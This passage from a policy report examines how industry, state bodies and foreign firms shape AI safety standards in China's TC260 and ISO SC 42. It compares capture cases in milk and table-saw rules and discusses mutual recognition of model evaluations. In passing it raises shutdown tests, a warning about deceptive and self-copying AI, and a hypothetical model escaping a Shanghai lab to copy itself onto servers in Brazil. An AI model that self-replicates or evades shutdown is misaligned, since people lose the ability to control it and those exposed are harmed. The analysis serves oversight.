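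State institutions run the group. AI Safety in China reports that chairman Zhou Bowen's four deputies come from the national computer emergency team, the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, a police ministry research institute and a state centre that evaluates information security. No company is represented in the leadership, though Zhou's laboratory trains AI models.

Companies are much more prominent among the drafters. The table sorts the organisations that TC260 credits in its national standard on generative AI and in the January 2026 draft guide on AI applications.

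| Type of organisation | GB/T 45654-2025 | January 2026 draft guide |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, including state-owned ones | 23 | 8 |
| Government institutes and centres | 6 | 12 |
| Universities | 8 | 0 |
| Other research institutes and laboratories | 4 | 2 |
| Total named | 41 | 22 |

The second list ends with "and others", so the total is higher. Neither list names a consumer group or a recognisably foreign company. Sheehan and Singer describe a similar mixture of state technical bodies, laboratories, universities and companies among the contributors to version 2.0 of the Framework.

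DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax therefore helped to write the tests that their own chatbots have to pass. There is good reason to include them because they know how the models work and which tests are practical, but they also know which tests their models would fail.

Fewer people probably shape the text than the number of organisations suggests. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which houses TC260's secretariat, comes first in both lists, and the same three people, Yao Xiangzhen, Hao Chunliang and Zhang Yanting, head both lists of individual drafters. CESI also certifies products and organisations against standards, according to Wilson's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2020). As both drafter and certifier, CESI has some reason to prefer requirements it can easily certify.

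Under state direction, too, regulated companies help draft the standards. China Mobile leads the work on the mandatory standard for AI agents and also sells AI services. SESEC lists human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown among the planned provisions, so China Mobile will help decide how strict the shutdown requirement for its own products is.

### Whether foreign firms have a vote

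In 2016, TC260 let Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM help draft its rules for the first time instead of only observing, according to CircleID's *China Taking Steps to Show it is Responsive to Foreign Concerns* (2016). USITO reported that four foreign companies had become full members of the committee, which then had 81 members. Its chairman was a CAC vice minister, and all seven vice-chairmen were officials.

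The four foreign companies could vote against a draft but could not block it on their own. Under rules that China adopted in 2017, a technical committee passes a draft if at least two-thirds of those voting support it and no more than a quarter oppose it. ISO's thresholds are almost the same. If all 81 members voted, 21 votes against would defeat a draft, so the foreign companies would need 17 Chinese members to vote with them.

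The 2017 rules also prevent any one interest, such as producers, from holding more than half the seats. They came out of a reform meant to broaden representation, as ANSI's *SAC Announces Draft Methods for the Administration of National Technical Committees* (2016) explains.

Foreign-invested companies' share of seats across all Chinese technical committees has recently fallen. SESEC reports that they held 3,517 seats (6.0 per cent) at the end of 2023 and 3,333 (5.4 per cent) in June 2025. The percentages imply that the total number of seats grew by roughly 3,000 even as these companies lost 184.

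A member must work for a legal entity established in China, according to *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, a guide for applicants from the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation. In 2017 guidance, SAC and two other departments promised foreign-invested companies the same treatment as Chinese ones but excluded the Chinese branches of overseas companies. Siemens can take part through its Chinese subsidiary, but a British university would need a legal entity in China.

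Rules that treat companies equally may not give them equal influence. Wilson testified in 2020 that some Chinese committees kept foreign companies out of decisions and approvals, and that others worked too fast for serious discussion. A company might have to review hundreds of pages of Chinese technical text at a single meeting. Wilson represented an American technology industry association, which had an interest in easier access. She also acknowledged that a 2019 law had promised to open the committees.

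Foreign-invested firms can therefore vote if they have a seat on the full committee. Membership of WG9 alone does not guarantee a vote, because the full committee, not the working group, formally reviews finished drafts.

### What happens to an objection

Chinese drafters must address the comments they receive. China's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022, translated by SESEC) require the file sent for approval to include a summary of the comments, the replies, and minutes signed by the experts at the review meeting. No article requires anyone to publish this file, though a committee may choose to release parts of it. The explanatory note published with the public draft covers major disagreements, but it comes out before the public has commented.

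This makes later changes hard to explain, such as the removal of TC260-003's warning about deceptive and self-copying AI. A developer may have asked TC260 to remove the warning, or the drafters may have thought that nobody could test for such behavior. Published comments and replies would help an outsider tell which explanation is right.

After publication, anyone may report problems with a Chinese standard or suggest changes through a government website. The authorities must normally review each standard within five years. SAC can issue an interpretation with the same force as the standard, and must publish it within 20 days. An interpretation could help if a developer exploited a loophole in a shutdown test, but SAC could also use one to loosen a requirement without another vote.

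SC 42 sends its replies to national bodies, so a British charity that objected through BSI might still have to ask BSI how its comment was handled. National bodies cannot use formal committee channels to circulate their positions during a ballot. ISO also does not allow proxy voting, so a small country that cannot take part in a vote cannot ask a like-minded neighbour to vote on its behalf.

### The price of a seat in SC 42

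The early SC 42 membership list covered 36 countries, a small minority of the world's states. Each national body decides how to form its country's position, and industry may play a large part. In the United States, the committee INCITS does the work for SC 42. ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) lists INCITS as the administrator for several related subcommittees, with a contact address at the industry association that Wilson represented.

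There appears to be no public count of SC 42's experts by employer. The nearest evidence is about the European committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that a little over half of that committee's members worked for companies or consultancies.

Taking part requires a lot of staff time. Suppose an expert spends half a day a week on drafts and calls and attends two week-long meetings a year. That comes to about 36 working days a year, or 108 over a three-year project, and travel costs are extra. This is negligible for a developer with 5,000 employees, but a charity with five would give up about 3 per cent of its working time for one seat on one standard. Small companies have a similar problem, and DIHK, the German chamber of commerce, has called for easier access for them in Europe.

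Money and expertise do not guarantee success in bodies such as ISO and IEC. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in several countries for *The New Global Rulers* (2011) and found that the best-organised national interests tended to prevail. Successful countries had coordinated standards systems, through which companies learned about new proposals early and presented a common position. European companies often had this advantage, but American companies often lacked it, despite their large home market, because many standards organisations competed within the United States.

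China's system looks well suited to this kind of contest. Its technical committees report to ministries, according to *China's rise as a standards power*, a study by the Dutch research institute Clingendael. Clingendael's *Standardisation in practice* describes how China gains influence within the formal rules by leading committees, hosting meetings and preparing complete proposals early.

But good organisation cannot make up for poor proposals. Wilson reported that Chinese government rewards had led some participants to submit irrelevant proposals or to split one proposal into several. Some international working groups responded by limiting each company to one contribution per agenda item. In her view, American and multinational companies were still the most influential in 2020. *Global rivalry over leadership in ICT standardization* likewise describes a long-standing contest between large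 companies, along with a newer rivalry between states.

Büthe and Mattli's finding is discouraging for efforts to limit catastrophic risk because the people a strict limit would protect are badly organised. A ban on releasing self-copying models might set a dozen developers back several months each, and each could pay someone to oppose it. The ban would protect billions of people, most of whom have never heard of SC 42 or TC260.

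### Raw milk and table saws

Regulatory capture occurs when a body that should protect the public serves the businesses it oversees instead. It can happen without bribery if a committee relies on companies for its information. Critics have alleged capture under both kinds of system.

In 2008 Chinese investigators found that milk suppliers had added melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk seem richer in protein. Six infants died and about 300,000 children fell ill. Two years later the health ministry issued a new mandatory standard for raw milk, GB 19301-2010. It lowered the minimum protein content from 2.95 to 2.8 per cent and raised the limit on bacteria from 500,000 to 2 million per millilitre, 20 times the European Union's limit.

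Wang Dingmian, head of a dairy association in Guangzhou, said in 2011 that large dairy companies had hijacked the standard. The health ministry denied this. Officials and other defenders of the standard argued that many small farms could not meet the old protein requirement, and that a stricter one might lead farmers to throw milk away or adulterate it again.

The lower limits gave the large dairies more milk to buy, but they also helped small farmers who would otherwise have lost their customers, so the accusation is plausible but unproven. Drafting records might have settled it, but when a consumer named Zhao Zhengjun asked for the minutes of a meeting on the standard, the ministry refused. In 2012 a Beijing court ordered the ministry to reconsider.

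The American case began when Steve Gass, a patent lawyer and amateur woodworker, invented a safer table saw in about 1999. The blade carries a small electrical signal that changes when skin touches the blade, and a brake then stops it within about five milliseconds. The major manufacturers declined to license the invention. In 2003 Gass and his colleagues petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal regulator, to require such a system.

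American law requires the commission to rely on a voluntary standard if it would adequately reduce injuries and companies are likely to comply. The voluntary standard for table saws came from UL, a safety organisation whose technical panel included manufacturers. The panel adopted better blade guards but did not agree to require skin detection. The commission's staff found no clear fall in injuries after the new guards came in. In 2023, twenty years after the petition, the commission was still only proposing a rule.

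The manufacturers had some reasonable objections. The brake would have made cheap saws much more expensive, and Gass held patents that could have forced his competitors to pay him. Still, tens of thousands of Americans a year needed medical treatment after touching a table saw blade, and the companies that would have had to pay for the brake had a large say in whether the standard required it.

The health ministry could have kept the stricter milk limits without the dairies' consent, and the American commission had the power to overrule the saw makers. Industry can capture the standards process even when the state has the final say, if officials accept industry's account of what is practical.

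An AI standard could repeat the table saw compromise if developers accepted rules on documentation and emergency drills but opposed a shutdown test that could keep a model off the market. The commission could count injuries to see whether the saw compromise had worked, but no regulator can check protection against loss of control that way.

### People represented in neither room

Suppose a model escapes from a laboratory in Shanghai and copies itself to rented servers in Brazil. Brazilians would be at risk, but they could not have voted on a TC260 limit. If the model came from San Francisco and the only limit was in the developer's own policy, they could not have voted on that either.

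SC 42 does better in principle, because Brazil's national body can vote on its drafts. ISO also recognises that developing countries need special measures if its standards are to reflect a worldwide consensus. But a country still has to find someone with the time and knowledge to take part, and its national body may send an expert from a local software company whose main concern is selling its products.

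World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give foreigners a limited say in the Chinese process. China must notify the WTO of planned mandatory standards, so the Brazilian government could comment on the one for AI agents. However, the rules aim to prevent unnecessary obstacles to trade, so Brazil has grounds to challenge a limit that needlessly keeps its products out of China, but not one that is too weak to protect Brazilians.

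A WTO committee has also said that an international standards body should let organizations from all WTO members take part and vote. ANSI (2008) argued on this basis that Chinese committees could not produce international standards unless everyone affected could vote, whatever their nationality. The same reasoning applies to American developers' policies.

TC260 or a company could let foreign experts inspect the tests behind a limit, repeat some of them and publish their objections, while keeping its authority to set the limit. This would be a more modest reform than giving every exposed person a vote, which is impractical and would be of little use to people who could not see the test results.

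### Accepting each other's test results

At WG9's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou Bowen proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts a test from an approved foreign laboratory instead of repeating it. Many countries, including China, already do this for electrical product safety through an IEC scheme.

Countries could recognise the same test result without agreeing on a limit, though they would still have to agree on the test method. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai finds that a model completes 11 of 20 self-copying tasks, or 55 per cent. China might allow the model's release under a limit of 60 per cent, while Britain might prohibit it under a limit of 50 per cent.

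Mutual recognition could also spread the effects of capture. If every country accepted results from every approved laboratory, developers would have good reason to choose the most lenient one. Spot checks would help. If a laboratory falsified ten results and foreign testers repeated a random fifth of its tests, the chance that they would miss all ten would be about 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. But the testers would need access to the models, and developers may refuse it for fear of losing trade secrets.

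Zhou's proposal does not commit the Chinese government, and no other government appears to have publicly accepted or rejected it. Chinese institutions have continued to discuss the subject, and in July 2026 the China AI Safety and Development Association organised a closed-door meeting on evaluation, standards and cooperation (Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026).

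Western governments have mostly worked with each other. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, founded a network of AI safety institutes in 2024 and have run joint tests, but China is not a member. The British and American institutes assessed China's Kimi K3 in July 2026 without partnering with a Chinese laboratory.

Neither the United States nor China has a body that could easily put mutual recognition into practice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the people who know how to test models lack the power to act on the results. CAISI, the American government's main centre for testing AI models, cannot license a model or stop its release. China has several expert institutions, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate the most advanced models.

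Secrecy is another obstacle. In June 2026 the White House ordered a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, with a secret benchmark to decide which models need scrutiny. China could hardly recognise the result of a test it was not allowed to see. Asia Society suggests biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be easier to start with, because neither government wants dangerous knowledge to reach third parties. Even there, the two governments could not exchange every test question, since some would reveal how to build a weapon.
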